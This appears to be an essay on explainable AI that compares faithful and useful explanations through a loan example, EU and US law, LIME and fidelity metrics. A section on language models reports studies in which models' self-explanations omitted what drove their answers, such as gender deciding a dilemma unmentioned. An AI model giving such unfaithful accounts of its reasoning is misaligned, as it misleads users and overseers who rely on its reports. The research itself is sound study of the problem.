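These data sets are small and simple by commercial standards, and Bordt and colleagues expect more freedom of choice in larger problems. They did not study whether banks exploit this freedom. But a bank could do so without falsifying anything, by picking the most convenient explanation.

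An invented example shows how. Ana applies for a loan at a bank that approves anyone with at least 40 points.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1 point per €1,000 a year) | 30 | 29 | +1 |
| Credit history (2 points per year) | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Postcode (−15 in some districts, otherwise 0) | −15 | −2 | −13 |
| Total | 27 | 41 | −14 |

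The bank refuses the loan and writes that Ana would have received it if she had earned €13,000 more. This is true, because 43 + 12 − 15 = 40. She would also have passed with seven more years of credit history (41 points) or with an address in another district (42 points). The bank can choose which of these changes to mention.

Income is the most plausible choice, since people expect banks to care about it, and it gives Ana nothing to complain about. But she earns slightly more than the average applicant who only just passed, and her postcode is almost all that separates her from those applicants. If the penalised districts are home mainly to an ethnic minority, the postcode might give her grounds for a discrimination complaint, but she will not think to make one if she believes the problem was her salary.

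A reason that played no part in the calculation would be worse still. If the bank told Ana she had not been in her job long enough, she might stay there for a year and apply again. Her credit history would then be a year longer, so she would score 29, and the bank would refuse her again.

The sentence about income passes a simple test of fidelity, because changing Ana's income does change the result. Supporters of fidelity therefore need a stricter standard than mentioning something that made a difference. Miller's account of contrast can supply one. Ana wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved other people, so the approved applicants are the foil, and her postcode explains the difference. This works only if the bank cannot choose the foil. Miller treats selecting causes as a service to the explainee, but an explainer whose interests oppose the explainee's can use it to serve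 their own.

Bordt and colleagues conclude, more radically, that an examiner who can run applications through a bank's system should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. The examiner would need that access to check the explanations anyway. In Ana's case, the examiner could resubmit her application with a different postcode and see it approved.

Direct testing does not depend on the bank's choice of words, but it is a remedy for regulators and courts. Ana cannot test the bank's system, and without some account of the decision she may not know there is anything to investigate. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an examiner could establish through testing. Their argument also raises a problem for a simple demand for fidelity, because if a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, a law that requires one may be impossible to satisfy. They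 accept that a strict legal duty to explain would rule out black boxes in high-risk uses, which brings them close to Rudin's position.

### What the law requires

Four legal rules bear on the dispute, three from the European Union and one from the United States.

| Rule | Who can benefit | What they are entitled to learn | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Applicable since May 2018 |
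| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of online platforms that recommend content | The main parameters of the recommender system | Applicable since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | Probably from December 2027 |
| Regulation B (US) | People whom a creditor refuses or treats unfavourably | The principal reasons | Notice duty dates from a 1976 law |

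In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the decision.

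A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over about a year. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much the GDPR required.

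In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. It could not withhold an explanation because the calculation was complex. The ruling favours fidelity on this point, since an account of some other procedure would not satisfy it, even if CK found that account helpful.

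But the judges also held that a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They noted that translations of the GDPR render "meaningful" differently. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both true to the procedure and usable by the person who receives it.

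The ruling largely settled whether the GDPR gave people any right to an explanation, which scholars still disputed when Bordt and colleagues wrote about it three years earlier. But it left explainers some freedom to choose what to explain. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, as the bank's sentence about Ana's income does.

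Other parts of the judgment would make it hard for the bank to stop there. Ana must be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used, including her postcode. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the bank used them. A list of income, credit history and postcode would not show her which one made the difference.

Companies can object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A company that objects must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. This lets an independent body compare the explanation with the real procedure, as supporters of fidelity would want.

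US law is more explicit about which factors an explanation must include. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the notices that Regulation B requires creditors to send when they refuse credit. Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

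The interpretation gives two sample methods for finding the principal reasons. One is to look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark. Ana's table uses this comparison, which puts her postcode first and excludes her income. But a creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice that named only the postcode could be faithful and Ana could still learn very little from it.

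The rule does not prescribe one method, and the choice of method can change which reasons a notice gives. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these add 4 units to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 units, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at a US bank would split the 4 units into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 units, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

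Shanklin and colleagues report that the US consumer finance regulator withdrew two guidance documents in 2025, including one from 2022 stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", which concerned practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. Neither change affected the duty itself.

The right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is limited. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, which include credit scoring, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its starting date is also open to argument. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for the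 listed systems, and the National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses postponed to 2 December 2027.

December 2027 seems the safer reading of when Article 86 starts to apply. The right depends on a system's classification as high-risk, and according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the later date covers systems with that classification. A refused applicant could still claim that Article 86 already applies, because it is not in the chapter that contains most of the high-risk rules.

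The amended Act also gives some support to direct testing. In the version prepared by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the EU's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to provide access to their systems and explain them. It can fine companies that supply misleading information.

The most relevant rule for recommender systems is Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the criteria.

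If Ana's service were a platform of this kind, it could comply by explaining that it relies mainly on the ratings of viewers with similar taste. It could not name genre as a main criterion, because genre plays no part. The article does not entitle Ana to an explanation of why she was shown film X in particular. It may not cover her service if the service only shows films it has licensed, because the Act's definition of an online platform concerns content that users provide. Even so, the article applies a basic standard of fidelity to low-stakes recommendations.

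### The reply from the side of usefulness

Supporters of usefulness can answer that a faithful explanation doesn't protect people who can't understand it. If the bank had sent Ana several thousand lines of code, she would have learned nothing about her postcode. A company could even deliberately hide something in a full disclosure.

This reply shows that disclosure is not enough. The CJEU reached the same conclusion about formulas, and Phillips and colleagues build it into their principles. But the reply is a little too sweeping, because Ana is not the only possible reader. Even a formula that is useless as an explanation can be valuable evidence for an expert like the one in Vienna, who can examine it on an applicant's behalf, or for a regulator, who can use it to find a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

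The reply is a much weaker defence of explanations that are easy to follow but unfaithful. If the bank falsely blamed the length of time Ana had been in her job, she would understand at once and then waste a year. The need for clarity is a reason for the bank to state the true factors in words she can use, and "your postcode lowered your score by 15 points" is no harder to read than a false reason.

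Cases are difficult when no short account of the model is accurate. For a loan, Rudin would have the bank use a simpler model, and the CJEU's ruling requires the bank to explain its procedure however complex it is. Few viewers of a film service would accept worse recommendations in return for a formula they could read. The service could still offer Ana a justification, as long as it does not present it as the reason the algorithm chose the film.

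## The case for simplified explanations tied to the algorithm

When no short account of a model is fully accurate, designers can still give an approximate one. Supporters of this approach compare explanations to scientific models, which can leave out friction or treat planets as points and still give good answers. In their view, an explanation may omit or even distort detail as long as it is right about what matters for the explainee's purpose. Miller's "model of self" is one such approximation. Unlike a justification, an approximate explanation must describe the algorithm that produced the recommendation. Ana's film service could round its numbers or leave out viewer C, but it could not falsely claim that genre played a role.

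Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares explanations to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding information. People can absorb only so much, so explanations stay about the same length as models grow and have to leave out more.

### True enough

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers of science traditionally require every statement in an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for a deep neural network, because even someone who examined all its weights could not trace a particular decision back through the layers to its causes. But people can gain understanding from things that are not literally true. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations and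 the positions of the tunnels so that passengers can follow it, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because its errors are irrelevant, or because it fails only in cases nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on how people use it. A subway map is good enough for changing trains but not for deciding whether to walk. "Viewers with your taste rated it highly" may be true enough if Ana only wants to know whether to watch film X, but not if she asks why her prediction was not higher, because it leaves out C's lukewarm rating.

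To keep understanding from becoming purely subjective, Páez first requires a simplified model to be as faithful as possible to the original and completely open about its limitations. Designers then have to balance fidelity against how easily the intended users can follow the model. He found little evidence about which kinds of model are easiest to follow. In one experiment, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems better with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules, but Páez considers the study too small and simple to be conclusive.

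Two of his examples help show how much falsehood is compatible with understanding. In one, from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. In the other, an engineer uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

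Newton's theory gives almost exactly the right forces for a bridge, whereas vandals had nothing to do with the fire. A rounded version of Ana's calculation is like the engineer's analysis. The claim that the service chose X because it is a thriller is like the story about vandals, and it is unacceptable even if explanations don't have to be literally true.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, a later book chapter, Páez connects understanding with successful use. People who understand a system can use their knowledge, for example to infer correctly what would have happened with different inputs, or to repair or game the system. Researchers can test for these abilities. This view also ties usefulness more closely to fidelity, since someone with a false idea of how a system works will eventually make a wrong prediction about it.

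### Different people ask different questions

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is opaque only to particular people who lack the knowledge they need, so there is reason to expect that no single simplification will suit everyone. He illustrates the argument with software that estimates loan risk, and borrows a list of six roles from other researchers.

| Role | In the loan example | What they need to know |
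|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the application | How to format entries such as the date of birth |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | Past applicant whose records trained the system | Which of their personal data the system contains |
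| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables produce the output |

Zednik sorts these people's questions using David Marr's scheme for explaining how brains process information. "What" questions are about which output follows from which input, "why" questions about which pattern in the world the system has picked up, and "how" questions about its internal workings. Executors, examiners and applicants mostly ask "why" questions. Zednik thinks they can often find an answer by looking at the system's surroundings instead of inside it.

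He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was actually detecting the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know this but doesn't need to know the network's weights. The explanation "It is responding to the clouds" omits almost everything about the network, but it helps the officer only because it is true of it.

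Zednik's description of what applicants need now looks too narrow. He thought European data protection law might entitle them to know which factors contributed to a decision but not how the system calculated it. The CJEU has since required companies to explain the procedure they applied. People in the same role can also want an explanation for different reasons. As an applicant, Ana may want to improve her next application or find out whether the bank discriminated against her, and a simplification that serves one of these aims can defeat the other.

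### Idealization and the charge of rationalization

Rudin's objection to surrogate models is one version of a wider charge that they only rationalize a decision, giving after-the-fact reasons that may have played no part in it. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) reconstructs the charge as the argument that a surrogate probably does not provide much understanding of the original model, because it works differently and sometimes gives a different output.

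Fleisher accepts that surrogates differ from the original in these ways, but denies that this prevents understanding. Scientists routinely use models with idealizations, features that misrepresent the thing under study. Students who learn Newton's mechanics do understand why objects fall, although a physicist who works on relativity understands it better. For Fleisher, people understand something if they grasp some information about its causal patterns (roughly, what changes when something else changes) and can use it. A surrogate can supply such information without copying the original's procedure.

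His best example is a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. A surrogate revealed that the classifier relied on snow in the background, because of a coincidence in its training pictures. The surrogate was far simpler than the classifier, but it was accurate about the snow, so developers could learn from it that the classifier would fail on other sets of pictures.

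A sceptic could reply that the developers learned everything from the true part of the surrogate, and that its false parts only made it easier to read. This seems right, but it barely weakens the practical case for simplification, because lay people cannot use an explanation they cannot read. Designers do, however, have to know which parts of a simplification are true. They have less excuse than scientists for not checking, because they can run the original model as often as necessary and compare the results, whereas a physicist cannot look up nature's complete equations.

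Fleisher sets a limit on simplification when people are owed a reason for how an institution treated them. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, income must actually have driven the decision. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" by pointing out that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth either. But Sullivan also separates idealizations from deceptive explanations and defines idealizations as intentional distortions, so an error that nobody chose or noticed would not qualify.

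### How LIME chooses a simple model

Fleisher's main example of a surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original model on every copy and then fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original case. The inputs that matter most in the simple model become the explanation.

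LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimizes this total:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

- *f* is the original model.
- *g* is a candidate for the simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few inputs.
- π (pi) gives each altered copy a weight, which is higher for copies closer to the case.
- L(f, g, π) is the error of *g* near the case. A common way to calculate it is to square the difference between *f* and *g* for each copy, multiply by the copy's weight, and add up the results.
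- Ω(g) (omega) is a penalty for complexity, such as a fixed charge for each input that *g* uses.

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its points table with a neural network that scores applications from 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 60. Ana gets 30. One candidate for *g* starts at 30 and adds 40 if her postcode changes. The other also adds 4 if her income rises by €5,000.

| Version of Ana's application | Weight | Network (*f*) | Postcode only | Postcode and income |
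|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Different postcode | 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| €5,000 more income | 0.5 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 78 | 70 | 74 |

The errors are:

postcode only: 0.5 × 4² + 0.25 × 8² = 8 + 16 = 24

postcode and income: 0.25 × 4² = 4

If Ω adds 30 for each input, the totals are 24 + 30 = 54 for the postcode-only model and 4 + 60 = 64 for the two-input model. The postcode-only model has the lower total, although its error is six times as large. Choosing the best-fitting numbers for both models would reduce the errors to 16 and just under 2, and the simpler model would still have the lower total. Ana would read that her postcode was the main reason for her low score, which is true enough for small changes to her application.

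The result depends on the penalty for complexity. If the penalty is below 20 per input, the larger model scores better, so the explanation includes income. The formula doesn't determine the right penalty, which depends on who will read the explanation and what they want to do with it. Someone has to choose it, and a bank might not choose the one that suits Ana.

### Where a local model breaks down

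Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that surrogates resemble scientific models, but treat this as a reason for caution. They warn that most such methods produce explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". Newton's physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. Experts know when to switch theories, but a loan applicant who receives a local explanation usually doesn't know where it stops being reliable.

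One problem is that the effect of a change may depend on its size. In Ana's case, an extra €5,000 of income adds only 4 points. But the network might add 45 points for an extra €20,000, which would be enough to get her the loan. The postcode-only model omits income because small changes in it hardly affect her score, so it wouldn't show her this possibility.

Inputs can also depend on each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example from Miller about someone who thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If the creature turns out to have three wings, it has probably lost one and is still a bee. If it has two wings, it may be a fly. The person would accept that it is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single pair of weights for legs and wings can represent this reasoning.

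LIME also needs something to compare each input with. It can delete a word from a document, but a loan model only accepts applications with a salary, so LIME has to substitute another salary, and there is no obvious one to choose. There is no obvious substitute for parts of a picture either. If LIME replaces them with grey, areas that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it blurs them, the model may appear to use only fine texture and ignore colour.

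Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on an approximation needs to know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They think trained experts can use approximations well but doubt that lay people can. They see more promise in counterfactual explanations, which software can compute exactly with the original model instead of an approximation. But a counterfactual may be irrelevant to the person's question, as the bank's sentence about Ana's income was.

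Páez quotes their condition with approval but draws the opposite conclusion. Because he thinks strictly true explanations of black boxes are unattainable, he wants researchers to build more simplified models and adapt them to their users. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether lay people can learn the limits of an approximation. In Ana's case, the bank could add that a much higher income would also have changed the result. That is easy with two inputs, but an approximation of a network with hundreds of interacting inputs may have too many limits to list.

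### Measuring fidelity

A designer who simplifies a model needs some way to tell how far the explanation departs from it. Researchers commonly use three kinds of test:

- **Agreement:** how often does the surrogate give the same output as the original?
- **Deletion:** how much does the output change if someone removes the inputs that the explanation cites, or removes everything else?
- **Prediction:** how well does the explanation predict the original's output when the inputs change?

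Measuring the fidelity of a single explanation can give different results depending on whether we compare decisions or scores. In the loan example, the postcode-only model and the network approve the same two versions of Ana's application and refuse the same two, so their decisions agree in 100% of cases, but their scores differ by as much as 8 points.

None of these tests depends on whether an explanation looks right to people, which can be a poor guide to its fidelity. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise objects against unrelated backgrounds. They planted shortcuts in the pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner that often appeared with the same type of object. Some of their training methods pushed the classifier's explanations to highlight the object. These methods increased the share of highlighting that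 fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but did not reliably improve fidelity. They also did little to stop the classifiers from using the shortcuts. On pictures where the shortcuts no longer matched the objects, they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for methods that changed the training pictures themselves.

Measures that do test fidelity can still differ on which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such measures and construct a small example in which a model uses four inputs, A to D, to give a case a score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three explanations rank the inputs differently, and each comes out best on one measure.

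| Top two inputs in the explanation | Error in predicting the effect of removing each input (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two are missing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

This can happen because the inputs interact. The model loses most of its score without A, but A and B alone produce only 1 point out of 20. All three measures are working correctly, but they test different claims: that the explanation gets the size of each effect right, that the top two inputs are enough to support the result, and that the model depends on them. Readers can't tell from a plain list of important inputs which of these claims is meant.

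Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a single but incomplete requirement. Anyone measuring it must first decide what the explanation claims, which alternative cases to compare, and how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose can settle some of these choices. For example, a credit-refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just passed. The US bank researchers' method for writing such notices, described earlier, allows this comparison, but their example uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every factor.

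How to measure the effects of factors that act together also remains an open choice. The bank researchers' method splits joint effects between factors, which kept two important factors out of the notice in the earlier example. Measuring the effect of correcting each factor separately would solve that problem, but it would fail when a penalty applies if either of two things is wrong. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would be counted as a cause.

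These results support the idea that fidelity must be judged with a purpose in mind, but they also reveal a weakness in it. If several measures are defensible, a company can pick the one on which its explanation scores best. This would be harder if the company chose the measure before seeing the results and published its reasons.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can explain their own answers in a few ordinary sentences. These explanations leave out nearly all of the computation behind the answer, so the models are now an important test of whether a simplified explanation can stay tied to an algorithm. It may not, because a model can generate a sensible reason whether or not that reason affected its answer.

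Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer, then judged another patient whose description differed in one or two details. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the second judgment, once without the explanation and once with it.

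The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if the observers' accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observers on balance.

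Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average gains by subject ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Average gains ranged from 28.0% to 33.2% across families with these substitutes, and from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

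That is a reasonable reading of the difference, but the substitutes achieved most of the gain without any special access to the model. If a model uses fairly sensible criteria to assess heart disease, an outsider who knows its answer can often guess those criteria. The strongest evidence that these explanations reflect the models' own reasoning is therefore the advantage of a few points, not the whole gain.

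For 5% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, the explanation also led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, although gender had determined its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

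This error was not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, changing someone's sex or race did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words and were not generally hiding social bias.

Other researchers test directly for unmentioned influences. They add a cue to a question, such as a hint that a certain answer is correct, and check whether the explanations from models that follow the cue mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, found that they did not always do so. Another 2025 study, by Matton and colleagues, found that models' explanations were less faithful on ethical questions, which fits the low gain for moral dilemmas.

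Mayne and colleagues argue that tests with cues are becoming less informative because newer models are less likely to follow the cues. This makes failures rarer, but it does not show that models now disclose more of what influences them. A model that follows only one cue in a hundred could still fail to disclose it.

The explanations can have good average results even though they omit some influences. An explanation that leaves out gender can still support accurate predictions about every pair of questions in which gender stays the same. If gender changes in only a few pairs, the omission will barely affect the average.

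### When prediction and fidelity coincide

An explanation's usefulness for prediction is good evidence of its fidelity when the test varies the inputs that might have caused the result a few at a time, including inputs the explanation omits. In such a test, a false explanation will usually lead to wrong predictions. For example, relabelling film X as a comedy does not change Ana's prediction, which shows that the thriller sentence is false.

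A less careful test could miss the error. If the viewers whose taste matches Ana's happen to love thrillers, her friends could use the thriller sentence to predict many of her future recommendations correctly, even though the service ignores genre. Rudin's surrogate that imitates an arrest model with a rule about race succeeds for the same reason. The thriller sentence helps predict recommendations, but it doesn't help change them or find out what caused them.

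A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. The observer may already predict the model perfectly, or may be unable to use the explanation, as with a printout of a network's weights. Some models also give different answers to the same question. For one model, Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency would limit even an ideal observer to a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounted for only part of the shortfall.

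Mayne and colleagues' test only partly meets the conditions for good evidence. Changing one or two details separates many causes that normally occur together, but the test can only change details that the datasets record. If every question contained the same hint, comparing the answers would never reveal its influence. They also caution that their measure is an average and that the models had no clear incentive to mislead anyone.

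A hospital choosing between two models could learn a good deal from such an average, but a patient could not use it to check whether her sex affected a diagnosis. Someone would have to change the sex in her record and run the model again.

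## What people value in everyday explanations

Miller's claim that people judge explanations more by usefulness than by probability is about behaviour, so it depends on experimental evidence. Most of the experiments ask people to choose or rate explanations of ordinary events, such as an illness or an accident. Several start from a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which, in Miller's summary, predicts that people will favour explanations that agree with their existing beliefs (coherence), cite few causes (simplicity) and account for many observations (generality). Psychologists such as Denis Hilton added relevance, meaning how well an explanation fits the question and the person asking it.

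### A patient with three symptoms

In 1993, the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested simplicity and generality with short stories. In one, Cheryl had the same three symptoms as the patient in Miller's 2020 talk. Participants rated how probable and how good an explanation was. Some read an explanation of a single symptom, such as that she had stopped exercising. Others read that three separate causes were all present, and others that she was pregnant. Pregnancy was rated higher than the single-symptom explanations, which supports generality, and higher than the three causes together, which supports simplicity.

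Miller also cites this experiment as evidence that people do not judge explanations mainly by probability, but it doesn't show that, because the participants may just have preferred the likelier explanation, as Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked people how probable each cause was. In every story, multiplying the estimates for the separate causes gives a lower probability than the estimate for the simple explanation.

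The figures in Miller's talk are therefore the reverse of what people in the experiment believed. His survey does report Lombrozo's objection and the experiments she ran to address it.

### Simple and probable diagnoses

Lombrozo, a psychologist, used invented diseases so that her participants would have few prior beliefs about them. Students at an elite university played doctor to an alien with two symptoms, such as sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the sore minttels, and a third caused only the spots. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

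When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Other students chose between two diseases that could each account for both symptoms, and 92% picked the more common one. Simplicity therefore matters when the probabilities are unknown, and probability matters when the explanations are equally simple.

Lombrozo then set the two against each other. In one experiment, 144 students read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In another, 108 students watched slides showing which of 75 aliens tested positive. Neither group learned how many aliens had both of the narrower diseases, so they had to work it out or guess.

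| Likelihood of the two diseases together, compared with the single disease | Chose the single disease after reading figures | Chose it after watching slides |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifteenth as likely | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times as likely | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 61% | Not tested |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% | 41% |

Only 18 students saw each set of written figures, so the 61% and the 67% differ by one person. Overall, though, students clearly chose the two diseases more often as these became more likely, but well over a third still chose the single disease when the odds were ten to one against it.

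An invented case shows how strong this preference is. Disease A affects 1 person in 1,000 and always causes both a rash and a fever. Disease B always causes a rash, and disease C always causes a fever. B and C each affect 1 person in 20, independently of each other. Nothing else causes either symptom. A patient has both symptoms.

chance of having B and C = 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

compared with A: 1/400 ÷ 1/1,000 = 2.5

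In a city of 100,000 people, about 100 have A and 250 have both B and C. Of the roughly 350 people with both symptoms, 29% have A and 71% have B and C. A doctor who wanted to be right as often as possible would always diagnose B and C.

Lombrozo compared her students with an idealized group in which the share choosing each explanation equals its probability. In the invented case, 29% of that group would choose A. Her students who read figures chose as if the odds in favour of the simpler explanation were about four times what the figures implied. Multiplying by four changes the odds from 2.5 to 1 against A to 4 to 2.5 in its favour, so about 62% of such students would choose A. Her margin of error for the multiplier is 2.3 to 6, which gives a range of 48% to 71%. The pair would have to be about four times as likely as A before half of these students chose it.

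Miller and colleagues fairly summarize this research as showing that people disproportionately prefer simpler explanations to more likely ones, but this doesn't mean the students cared little about probability. About half of those who read the figures gave probability as the reason for their choice, including some who had chosen the less likely explanation. They seem to have used simplicity as a clue to what was probable.

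A final experiment supports this reading. Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, in the version where the pair was 1.5 times as likely as the single disease. The share choosing the single disease, the simpler but less probable explanation, fell from 61% to 17%. When students were instead asked for the "most likely" explanation without being given that number, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61%.

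An earlier study by David Lagnado supports the same conclusion. He gave 20 computer science graduates the probability of each explanation, and none preferred the simple one when it was less likely. However, each graduate saw several versions of the problem, which may have made it obvious that the study was about probability.

Preferring a simple explanation can also distort people's beliefs. When the slides made the pair of diseases twice as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Students who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

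### A replication that helps Miller

*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), a later replication, provides better evidence for Miller's claim. The researchers ran two studies, each with 233 American adults, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Using 100-point scales, some participants rated how probable each explanation was and others rated how satisfying it was. In the first study, the simple explanation scored 35 points higher for probability and 37 points higher for satisfaction.

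In the second study, participants received figures for how common each disease or pair of diseases was and how often it produced the symptoms. After Vrantsidis and Lombrozo adjusted for these figures, the simple explanation still rated 13 points higher for probability and 24 points higher for satisfaction. Clearer information reduced its advantage in probability but had little effect on its advantage in satisfaction. When a cause was one percentage point more common, its probability rating rose by 0.54 points and its satisfaction rating by only 0.18.

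How satisfying people find an explanation is only loosely related to how probable it is. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people may also like simple explanations because they are easier to take in or more elegant. Neither reason makes an explanation more useful for a particular purpose, so the result supports Miller's point about probability better than his point about usefulness.

### When people want more causes

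The preference for simplicity is also less general than the alien disease studies suggest. Zemla and colleagues (2017) studied everyday explanations. They collected answers from "Explain Like I'm 5", a Reddit forum with several million visitors a month, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. Participants rated each answer's overall quality and attributes including simplicity, coherence and how true it seemed.

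In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) report that explanations tended to get higher ratings when they were longer, included more causal mechanisms, or seemed to be written by an expert. People may want enough causes to make the outcome look inevitable. It is also possible that people who know more write longer answers, and that readers respond to signs of knowledge.

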